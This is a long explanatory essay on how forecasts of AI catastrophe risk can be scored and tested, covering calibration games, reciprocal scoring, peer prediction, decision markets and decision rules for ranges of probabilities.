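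Their 2011 survey gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster can state only multiples of 1/k (0%, 5%, 10% and so on if k is 20) and tries to keep the calibration error small, while the opponent tries to make it large. Suppose the opponent has to announce a plan first, which may involve rolling dice. The forecaster can then calculate each day's chance of rain under the plan and report it, rounded. Over a long run, the expected calibration error is at most 1/k. By the minimax theorem of game theory, players in such a game who may randomise do equally well whether they commit to a strategy before or after the other side. So the forecaster has a random method that achieves the same result without hearing the plan.

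A tester could look for patterns as well as overall frequencies. If the weather always alternates between two dry days and two wet days, a constant forecast of 50% matches the frequency of rain overall, on odd days and on even days, even though it always rains after two dry days. But Foster and Vohra report that an ignorant forecaster can pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out, all at once. They also point out that calibration guarantees nothing about the next forecast, only that past forecasts will agree with past outcomes at some distant date.

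AI developers are probably not running such a procedure, which also needs a long series of questions that are answered quickly. The theorem still limits what anyone can infer from good calibration, because forecasters can achieve it without knowledge.

### Other tests that ignorance can pass

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a very wide class of other tests also fails to screen out ignorant forecasters. If a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of outcomes and is unlikely to fail someone who states the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with the same high probability on every sequence of outcomes. The proof again uses a game, in which an opponent chooses the weather. Because the test is likely to pass the true probabilities however the opponent chooses, even at random, an ignorant forecaster also has a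 strategy that is likely to pass.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give an easy example. The test compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. The forecaster starts at 50%, then says 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. After the first day, the forecaster is predicting with certainty that tomorrow will be like today. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain.

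Dawid's test would catch that trick. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any test based only on the outcomes and forecasts so far, there is a random method of forecasting that passes it. The test need only be one that rarely fails a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. This holds even with unlimited data. Shmaya (2008) extended the result to tests that may need an infinite record before they reject anyone. Keeping the test secret doesn't help either, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones, and such a mixture is itself a test of the same kind.

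Some tests can catch an ignorant forecaster, but they require more than a record of forecasts. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test that requires the expert to submit a complete theory before any data arrive. The theory gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, including histories that never happen. An AI developer would have to state in advance what risk it would report after every possible sequence of incidents and test results. The true theory rarely fails this test, while every strategy available to an ignorant forecaster fails on some sequences. But those failures may be rare in practice, because for any finite list of candidate laws governing the data, an ignorant forecaster can still find a strategy that passes with probability close to 1 under each of them.

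Another solution is to make an assumption about the data. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that needs only forecasts and outcomes, and that a false expert can't manipulate, if the data are exchangeable. This means that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. AI incidents do not fit this assumption well, since both the models and the safeguards change from year to year.

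Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, instead define an expert as someone who can find things out, even if they know no more than a charlatan at the start. The tester offers a contract under which the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome they think least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. Their example has two possible outcomes and two theories, each of which gives a different outcome a 75% chance. A pilot study points to the right theory 75% of the time. A forecaster who thinks the theories equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, and doing the study first cuts this to 37.5%.

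Suppose a contract pays $45 and carries a $100 penalty, and the study costs $5. A charlatan with even odds expects to lose $5 and should refuse the contract. An expert with the same odds can run the study and expect to gain $2.50. But a charlatan who is sure enough of one outcome will still accept, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan. If experts cannot learn anything new, a contract acceptable to all of them deters no charlatans. This suggests considering what evaluators of AI risk can find out as well as their initial probability estimates.

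### Calibeating

Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that testers should use the Brier score and not calibration alone. In the earlier rain example, calibration alone cannot distinguish forecaster A, who always gave the base rate, from the better-informed B. However, the Brier score has no natural pass mark. If each day's weather were a fair coin toss, no one could expect to score better than 0.25. A Brier score is therefore most informative when used to compare forecasters on the same questions.

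Foster and Hart then ask whether a badly calibrated expert can become calibrated without losing the ability to tell cases apart. Their method, which they call calibeating, replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days when the expert said 70%, the method changes the expert's next 70% forecast to 40%. They prove that, for any expert and any weather, this lowers the Brier score by the expert's entire calibration error, apart from a shortfall that vanishes as the record grows.

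Correcting forecasts this way can greatly improve a score. Forecaster C from the opening section said 40% before every dry day and 60% before every wet one. C's corrected forecasts would be wrong only on the first day at each figure, and the Brier score over the 100 days would fall from 0.16 to about 0.003. The same method would go badly wrong for ratings of catastrophic AI risk. No model rated "very low" has yet caused a catastrophe, so the corrected forecast for the next model with that rating would be exactly zero.

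*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) places this work in machine learning, where the expert may be a model whose outputs someone wants to correct. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart 2025, latest version June 2026) examines whether the results depend on the Brier score. A forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score in the long run is also calibrated by every other proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, a condition that excludes the log score. Calibeating does not carry over in the same way, because a correction that improves the Brier score can make another score worse.

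Their counterexample to the simple method uses weather that alternates between dry and wet, starting dry, and an expert who always gives the same forecast. The corrected forecast is the running frequency of rain, which is exactly 50% before each dry day (taking 50% as the starting forecast) and just below 50% before each wet one. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the corrected forecast is 50% or more would be wrong every day, while someone who always or never carries one would be wrong only half the time.

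In the same work, Foster and Hart connect calibration to regret, which is how much better a user would have done, looking back, with the best fixed rule for turning each stated probability into an action. They prove that this regret equals the calibration error if the scoring rule comes from the user's own gains and losses. A forecasting method is therefore calibrated under every bounded proper rule exactly when every user with bounded stakes has no regret in the long run.

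In the umbrella example, the person who followed C's figures lost 70 points and regrets all of them, because they would have lost none by carrying the umbrella only on days when C said 60%. A said 30% every day. The person who followed A also lost 70 points but has no regret, because they would have lost 90 by never carrying an umbrella. Having no regret means only that the person could not have done better with the same forecasts.

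A calibration error that barely affects the Brier score can still lead to large regret when the stakes are high, as when a developer mistakes a 1% risk of catastrophe for 0.1%.

### How selection distorts a record

All these results assume that nobody picks the cases after seeing how they turned out. In Dawid's theorem, a tester can choose any set of days, as long as they decide whether to include each day before they know its weather. Dawid notes that the theorem would otherwise fail, since a tester could choose only the dry days and make any forecaster look wrong.

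Disaster forecasters often face this kind of test, because people ask after a disaster who predicted it. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 1% chance of a serious accident, and ten accidents occur.

| Forecast for every plant | Brier score on the ten accidents | Brier score on all 1,000 plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The alarmist wins easily if only the accidents are scored, despite losing badly overall. Someone judged only on disasters does best by always predicting one. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, and using a proper scoring rule doesn't remove it, because the problem is which cases are scored. People who care most about disasters can instead use the weighted rules that Waghmare and Ziegel describe, which put more weight on high-impact outcomes but still score every forecast. For example, a rule for death tolls might count only the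 part of each forecast above 1,000 deaths, but still score forecasts for years in which nobody died.

The record on AI catastrophe has the opposite bias. It contains only cases in which no catastrophe happened, and a forecast of zero always scores best on those. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the record will always have this bias, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

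Questions that resolve early cause a similar problem. A question like "Will this happen before 2037?" can resolve as yes at any time but as no only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and 30 of them do, spread evenly over the period. After three years, nine questions have resolved, all as yes. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the full set but has a Brier score of 0.49 so far, while someone who said 90% every time has 0.01. The organiser can avoid this by waiting for the whole set to close before scoring it, or by asking separate questions with earlier deadlines.

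The choice of questions affects a forecaster's score even when nobody knows the answers yet. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.25 on 50 hard questions can bring the average down to 0.05 by adding 200 easy ones and giving the correct answer a 99% chance each time. Tournament organisers also need questions that resolve soon and have clear answers. A published record may therefore not be a fair sample of the questions a safety team needs to answer, even if it is a fair sample of the questions that were easy to ask.

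### From short, frequent questions to long, rare ones

A forecaster's record on ordinary short-range questions gives an estimate of how often events happen when the forecaster assigns them, say, a 1% chance. Using that record to judge a forecast about an AI catastrophe in 2050 assumes that the same frequency would hold for long-range forecasts of rare events. Results on short-range questions cannot confirm that assumption on their own.

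The assumption is most plausible if accuracy comes from general habits, such as starting from base rates and avoiding wishful thinking, which should help with any question. It is less plausible if accuracy comes from feedback. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite evidence from geopolitical tournaments that forecasters who revised their predictions more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time, although how often they revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts. A developer deciding on a release has to rely on an early forecast because it cannot wait for 20 years of revisions.

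Even if events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance have happened 20% of the time over hundreds of questions, that record doesn't show whether the forecaster can tell 0.1% from 1%. By the rule of three, just ruling out a true rate of 1% would take about 300 questions rated at 0.1%, with none of the events happening.

How far skill carries over from short-run forecasts to forecasts of catastrophe can matter more than the record itself. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.3% and has an excellent short-run record, while another puts it at 1.5% and has a poor one. Readers who accept both records can still reach different estimates. A reader who thinks skill carries over completely should settle on 0.3%. One who thinks it doesn't carry over at all has no reason to prefer either forecaster and might take the average, 0.9%. A reader who gives each possibility a 50%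 chance would estimate 0.6%.

Researchers can test the assumption in steps. They can check whether the people who do best on one-year questions also do best on five-year and ten-year ones, and whether people who are calibrated at 20% are also calibrated at 2%. Success at each step would make the next more believable, but extending the assumption to catastrophes that have never happened would still be a judgement. Researchers have also compared people's short-run accuracy with their long-run views on AI, as a later section describes. This comparison can show what accurate short-run forecasters believe about the distant future, but not whether they are right.

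## Scoring forecasts whose outcome is never observed

Scoring a forecast requires an observed outcome, and a forecast about an AI catastrophe may never have one. The event may be decades away, it may leave no one alive to score the forecast, or the developer may withhold the model and never learn what releasing it would have done.

Waiting for the outcome before scoring a forecast can reward dishonesty. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check. It gives the example of an expert who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter and is paid when the quarter ends. The firm cannot pay if it goes bankrupt, so the expert does best by reporting zero. The same problem arises when a catastrophe would prevent scoring. A forecaster who believes the risk is q and reports p receives the Brier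 penalty p² only if the catastrophe does not happen. The expected penalty is therefore (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. Scoring only a random sample of forecasts does not create this incentive, provided that a forecast is equally likely to be sampled whether or not the event happens.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. An organiser splits forecasters with strong track records into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. The organiser can pay them within days, even for a question about 2100. If people expect the other group to research the question and report its best estimate, they can best predict its median by doing the same research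 themselves.

The players can also settle on a bad answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if all three give the same number. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick web search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. To rule out the low-effort answers, everyone must believe that at least one participant always does the serious modelling, and that anyone else who did it would reach the same number.

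The main experiment used questions that would soon have answers, so the researchers could check accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups that could win $100 prizes for accuracy, for closeness to a panel of 17 superforecasters, or by lottery. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, where lower is better.

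| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best estimates, matching the panel worked as well as real scoring. It did slightly worse across the five percentiles, but that measure is poor. It adds up the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number five times.

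Lehmann points out a bigger limitation, which is that a study of AI catastrophe would have only two groups guessing about each other, with no superforecaster panel like this one. The superforecasters here were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, and the participants had good reason to think the panel knew more than they did.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. In a later survey, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said their reports typically differed from their beliefs by about 15%. But with no new policy, the forecasters' median estimates were 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about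 110,000 in 2021. The true figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. If the other team's median was near 280,000, anyone who foresaw the real toll would have lost money by reporting it.

Reciprocal scoring cannot penalize an error that both groups share, and such errors occur in forecasts about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on near-term questions, and both underestimated AI progress.

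The method also discourages people from using information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues think large teams can solve this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But an employee who has seen a developer's confidential test results knows that no outside team can find them, and would score best by ignoring them.

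Some people treat skill at predicting other forecasters as a sign of good judgement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that, in the same tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have understood the opposing arguments better. A simpler explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, so those whose views are close to the group's predict it well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which fits the simpler explanation. If most participants had been very worried, the worried ones might have been the best predictors.

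### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction rewards people for honestly reporting what they have seen. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) describes the original version, in which the organiser uses each person's report to predict another person's report, then pays the first person according to how that prediction scores under a proper scoring rule.

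Suppose two evaluators test a model independently. Everyone knows that 20% of such models are dangerous, and that a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The chance that one evaluator gets an alarm is therefore 57% if the other got one and 14% if not. The organiser takes the figure that matches an evaluator's report as a forecast that the other will report an alarm, and applies the Brier score to it. If the other evaluator is honest, an evaluator who got an alarm expects a penalty of 0.25 for reporting it and 0.43 for hiding it.

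Evaluators do even better if they agree to always report "no alarm". Their average penalty is then 0.02, compared with 0.15 if both are always honest. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people played a simple game of this kind many times. They quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people on flat pay were more honest. The repetition made coordination unusually easy, but evaluators who assess many models for the same few companies also meet repeatedly.

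The organiser must also know the 20%, 80% and 10% in advance, and those are the kind of numbers that experts on AI risk dispute. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. In its simplest form, the score is

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(zⱼ / xⱼ)

Here k is the person's own answer, xⱼ is the share of people who give answer j, yⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and zⱼ is the person's own prediction. The part before the plus sign, called the information score, is high for answers more common than the group predicted. The rest is a penalty for predicting the shares inaccurately, and is zero for a perfect prediction.

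The table applies the information score to a very large group of honest evaluators with the same tests as before.

| Model | Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Alarm | 80% | 42.6% | 0.63 |
| Dangerous | No alarm | 20% | 49.7% | −0.91 |
| Safe | Alarm | 10% | 15.8% | −0.46 |
| Safe | No alarm | 90% | 80.6% | 0.11 |

An evaluator who got an alarm thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the model is dangerous, so they expect a score of 0.27 for reporting the alarm and −0.57 for hiding it. Honest reporting has the higher expected score because people who get an alarm have reason to expect more alarms than the rest of the group does.

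The proof assumes a very large group whose members started with the same beliefs and made independent observations. Lehmann notes that real respondents often start with very different beliefs, that the method only works for categorical answers, and that people can again collude. Even when the method works, it rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If every evaluator relies on the same faulty test, they will all honestly report that a dangerous model is safe. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the score to train language models, with groups of 64 responses. Responses from one model probably share its mistakes, so they are unlikely to count as independent observations.

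Most experiments on the truth serum have told participants only that honesty will maximise their reward, without explaining the formula. This seems to work. In one study, people who made real donations gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked hypothetically said they would give 77%. Adding the statement about honesty lowered the hypothetical figure to 47%. But the statement alone may have caused that drop, and it is true only if everyone else is honest too. Experts on AI risk could discover this by looking up the formula. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend such methods for policy or business.

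### Scoring against a later panel

An organiser can also let a future panel decide what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in LEAP, its monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Respondents read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's report first presented this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

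The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two are different. Take an expert who really does see a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The average share they should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This is their best answer under squared error, which the survey used. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the median. A reader also can't tell from the answer what the respondent believes. Someone who says 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not and expect the panel to be unanimous either way, or may expect the panel to split evenly whatever happens.

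Some respondents probably misread the question, which ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster said he had. In the institute's corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, a researcher at the institute, defended the design on the grounds that researchers can score a prediction about the panel, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. He also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the panel for scoring. This seems better, since readers mostly want to know what the experts believe.

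A later panel helps most when the outcome is vague but can be observed by the time the panel meets. A panel in 2030 can judge whether progress was rapid, but it could only forecast whether a catastrophe will happen before 2100.

### Signposts and conditional trees

A signpost is a near-term event that would change the estimate of a distant one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend choosing signposts that correlate strongly with the distant outcome and weakly with one another, so that each adds something new. They also recommend pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, to give forecasters some feedback within days.

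The laws of probability limit how far a signpost can move an estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, gives a signpost a 10% chance, and would raise the risk to 5% if it appeared. The estimates with and without the signpost must average to 1%:

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × r = 1%

So r, the risk if the signpost does not appear, must be about 0.56%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate to 5% if the signpost appeared, but would not lower it otherwise, is inconsistent. The estimate after a signpost also can't exceed the original estimate divided by the signpost's probability. A signpost with a 10% chance of appearing can raise the estimate at most tenfold, and one with a 50% chance can at most double it.

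Researchers can rank signposts by how much they expect the answers to change the final estimate. In this example, the expected change is 0.8 percentage points, half of it from the small chance of a large rise and half from the large chance of a small fall. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used such a ranking in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed AI experts and skilled forecasters to build trees of linked questions, in which each answer changes the probabilities further along, and produced 75 questions. Judged by superforecasters' conditional forecasts, the average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) then put four of the best signposts to the public, along with the final question of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

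Even good signposts may do little to resolve a disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people, some very worried about AI and others sceptical of the danger, to find the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people put their own probabilities into someone else's tree, which can show whether they disagree about how likely a signpost is or about what it means.

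Outcomes can settle only the disagreement about how likely a signpost is. If the signpost appears, we can score the people who gave it 10% and those who gave it 40%, but not the claim that the risk of catastrophe is now 5%.

### Testing how estimates change

It is possible to test some features of a forecaster's reasoning with no outcome at all. Someone who expects to give a higher estimate next year should raise it now, so a rational forecaster's estimates should not drift in a predictable direction. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), developed a test from this idea. If p₀ is today's estimate and p₁ is tomorrow's, and p₁ equals p₀ on average, then

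E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)]

The left side measures how much the estimate moves, and the right side measures how much uncertainty falls. The two should match on average over any number of steps, so estimates that keep jumping should also be getting closer to 0 or 1.

Suppose a developer's successive reports put a risk at 1%, 4%, 1%, 5% and 2%. The squared changes add up to 0.0043, but uncertainty has risen from 0.0099 to 0.0196. One such sequence could be bad luck, but dozens from the same team would suggest that it overreacts to news. Too little movement would suggest that it underreacts. The test requires numbers, so nobody can apply it to a change from "very low" to "low".

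A forecaster who always says 1% passes the test without knowing anything. Rational estimates can also appear to drift. If someone estimates a 10% risk of catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly, the estimate should fall to about 9% after a year without one. The small chance that the catastrophe happens and the estimate jumps to 100% balances that fall. But if nobody would survive the catastrophe, every record anyone can examine will contain only the falls.

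### When only the chosen option has an outcome

Forecasts that guide a decision create another incentive to misreport. Suppose a developer will release a model only if a forecaster puts the risk of a serious incident below 1%, and the forecaster earns one point minus the Brier score after a release and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who believes the risk is 2% gets nothing for saying so, because the developer holds the model back. Reporting 0.9% leads to a release and an expected 0.98 points. If the forecaster instead pays the Brier score as a fine after a release, the incentive reverses. Someone who believes the risk is 0.5% then does better to report 2%, because this prevents the release and avoids the fine.

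In this example, a fixed score of 0.9901 points when the developer holds back the release would remove the forecaster's incentive to steer the decision. A forecaster who believes the risk is exactly 1% expects the same score after a release. But one who believes the risk is higher can report any figure above 1% and get the same score, so the developer learns only that the forecaster puts the risk above the threshold.

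Suppose a developer will adopt whichever of two safeguards a forecaster says is more likely to work. The forecaster believes that safeguard A has a 60% chance of working and B a 10% chance. An honest report leads the developer to pick A, and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster says that A has only a 5% chance, the developer picks B, and the expected score improves to 0.09 because B's failure is easy to predict. The false claim about A doesn't affect the score, because A is never tried. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically gives the right incentives under this decision rule. This rules out the Brier and log scores. They found an asymmetric rule that works for a single expert, but proved that in a decision market, where many people trade on what would happen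 under each option, a trader can always gain by exploiting the decision rule.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the score of the forecast for the chosen option by that option's chance. If the less favored safeguard has a 1% chance and is chosen, the decision maker multiplies its forecast's score by 100. Each forecast then has the same expected weight whatever the forecaster says about the other options, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues also showed that these incentives require every option to have some chance of being chosen.

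For a dangerous model, randomising means sometimes releasing it against the forecasters' advice. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, a 1-in-1,000 chance of release adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. Few boards or regulators would agree to go ahead whenever release was drawn, even if that added risk seemed reasonable in exchange for honest forecasts. If forecasters expect the developer to back out, they lose the incentive to forecast honestly. The organiser would also have to multiply the score by 1,000, which turns a Brier penalty of 0.81 into 810, and the penalty could not be collected after a large enough catastrophe. Randomising between two safeguards that both seem adequate is much easier to accept, but the developer learns little from it about the releases it fears most.

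Without randomisation, even honest conditional forecasts can mislead about a decision's effect. Karger and colleagues note that someone who thinks masks save lives might still predict more COVID-19 deaths if the government mandates them, because a mandate is more likely in a severe epidemic. Similarly, a forecaster might see less risk if a developer releases a model than if it doesn't, because good test results make a release more likely. Karger and colleagues therefore told forecasters to assume that each policy took effect at once with everything else unchanged. Forecasts made this way estimate the effect of the decision itself, but that effect usually can't be observed, so they had to use reciprocal scoring.

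### Warnings that change the outcome

A public forecast can also change the risk it describes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident, and the developer will add safeguards that cut this to 0.1% if the forecast is above 1%. No forecast can then be accurate, because the risk stays at 10% if the forecast is 1% or lower and falls to 0.1% if it is higher. The best expected Brier score comes from forecasting just over 1%, which triggers the safeguards while staying as close as possible to the remaining 0.1% risk. A forecaster who honestly reports the original 10% risk triggers the same safeguards but gets a worse expected score.

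A more gradual response can make an accurate forecast possible. Suppose each percentage point of forecast risk led to safeguards that cut the original 10% risk by four points. A forecast of 2% would then be correct, because 10 − 4 × 2 = 2. Forecasters can also estimate the risk with and without safeguards separately, although only one of the two estimates can be compared with an outcome.

All these methods assume that forecasters care mainly about their scores. Lehmann notes that advisers usually care about the decision too and may shade their answers to influence it. A proper scoring rule does little to deter this when the risk is small. Suppose an employee believes a risk is 2% but knows that a model will be released if they report just under 1%. The false report worsens their expected Brier score by about 0.0001. If each point were worth $100,000, lying would reduce their expected pay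 by about $10 under the Brier score and about $390 under the log score. An employee whose shares would gain more than $390 from the release would still profit from lying under either score.

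## Deciding when experts can give only a range of probabilities

The scoring rules described so far require a forecaster to name one probability. But an expert on AI risk may be willing to say only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.3% and 10%. Statisticians call such a range an imprecise probability and treat it as a set of probabilities, each of which the expert considers compatible with the evidence.

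An expert who gives a range of probabilities, such as 0.3% to 10%, doesn't say which figures inside it are more likely. An expert who thought 1% much more plausible than 9% could weight the figures and calculate one average probability. According to Cooke, the statistician Peter Walley defined a range by the gap between a person's buying and selling prices for a lottery. With a range of 0.3% to 10%, the expert would pay up to $0.30 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, sell one for $10 or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between.

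The same range of probabilities can describe different situations. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguish a coin with a fixed but unknown bias from a series of coins with different biases. A range for AI risk could likewise mean that the risk has one unknown value, or that different AI models carry different risks. It may also mean only that two experts disagree.

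Höltgen calls a set of ranges calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. A developer that gave each of 1,000 releases a 0.3% to 10% risk of catastrophe would be calibrated if between 3 and 100 catastrophes occurred. A forecaster who always gives a range of 0 to 100% is calibrated whatever happens.

### Which ranges settle a decision

A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a developer can release a model now or pause for more safety work. The pause costs 1 unit, a catastrophe costs 500, and the pause halves the risk. If the risk without a pause is p, the expected losses are

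500p for releasing now

1 + 250p for pausing

Pausing is better when 250p is more than 1, which means p is above 0.4%. If the experts' range is 0.5% to 10%, the developer should pause, even though the top of the range is 20 times the bottom. If it is 0.01% to 0.3%, the developer should release. If it is 0.3% to 10%, the developer needs a rule for choosing, because the range includes values on both sides of 0.4%. At 0.3%, releasing loses 1.5 units and pausing loses 1.75, while at 10%, releasing loses 50 and pausing loses 26.

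One option is to average the range and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The midpoint of 0.3% and 10% is 5.15%, so the developer pauses. But the answer can depend on the kind of average. For a range of 0.01% to 1%, the developer would pause based on the midpoint, 0.505%, but release based on the geometric mean, 0.1%, which gives equal weight to a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall.

Under maximin expected utility, the developer finds the worst expected result of each option over the whole range and picks the option whose worst result is best. Here the worst case for both options is a 10% risk, and the developer pauses because losing 26 is better than losing 50. In this example, the rule recommends a pause whenever the top of the range is above 0.4%, however low the bottom is. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 review of climate-economy models, describes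 the maximin approach as often too conservative.

Under minimax regret, the developer picks the option whose largest regret across the range is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is how much more it loses than the better option. For 0.3% to 10%, the largest regret from releasing is 24 units (50 − 26) and the largest from pausing is 0.25 (1.75 − 1.5), so the developer pauses. In this example, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the range, because regret grows at the same rate on both sides of 0.4%.

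The table compares the three rules. The last column gives the most that a study revealing the true risk could be worth.

| Experts' range | Midpoint | Maximin | Minimax regret | Highest value of a perfect study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.3% | Release | Release | Release | 0 |
| 0.01% to 0.6% | Release | Pause | Release | 0.33 |
| 0.3% to 10% | Pause | Pause | Pause | 0.25 |
| 0.5% to 10% | Pause | Pause | Pause | 0 |

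*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that maximin and minimax regret agree only in special cases. Maximin also does not always favor pausing. Suppose some experts think a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead, and so raise the risk by a tenth instead of halving it. At a 10% risk, pausing would then lose 56 units and releasing would lose 50, so maximin favors releasing. Minimax regret still favors a pause, because the largest regret is 24 for releasing and only 6 for pausing.

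Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the research institute RAND developed another approach, called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer to run each strategy through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and design a strategy that copes better, often by adapting as evidence arrives. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) advise against planning around one best estimate of the future. For the pause, analysts might vary its cost and effectiveness as well as the risk. A pause that cost 5 units and removed only a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 10%. The developer might then plan a short pause and extend it only if the safety work was succeeding.

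This method may still rely on hidden probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise that worry in *Tough enough?* about "robust satisficing", which means choosing a strategy that does well enough across a wide range of futures. For a risk between 0.01% and 1%, pausing beats releasing in 61% of futures if the analyst spaces them evenly, but in only 20% if the spacing is even on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who counts futures has therefore chosen a probability distribution without saying so. Analysts can avoid this by only listing the conditions in which each strategy fails, but the developer must then judge how seriously to take those conditions. Mogensen and Thorstad also question why anyone should accept a strategy that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

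### When more evidence is worth buying

A study is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If the range is 0.5% to 10%, finding the exact figure has no value, because the developer will pause anyway. If the range is 0.3% to 10%, a study helps a developer that would otherwise pause only if it shows that the risk is below 0.4%, and then it saves at most 0.25 units. No study can be worth more than 1 unit, because pausing at once is at most 1 unit worse than proceeding. The range of 0.01% to 0.6% is much narrower in percentage points, but narrowing it further could be worth more, because neither choice is clearly safe.

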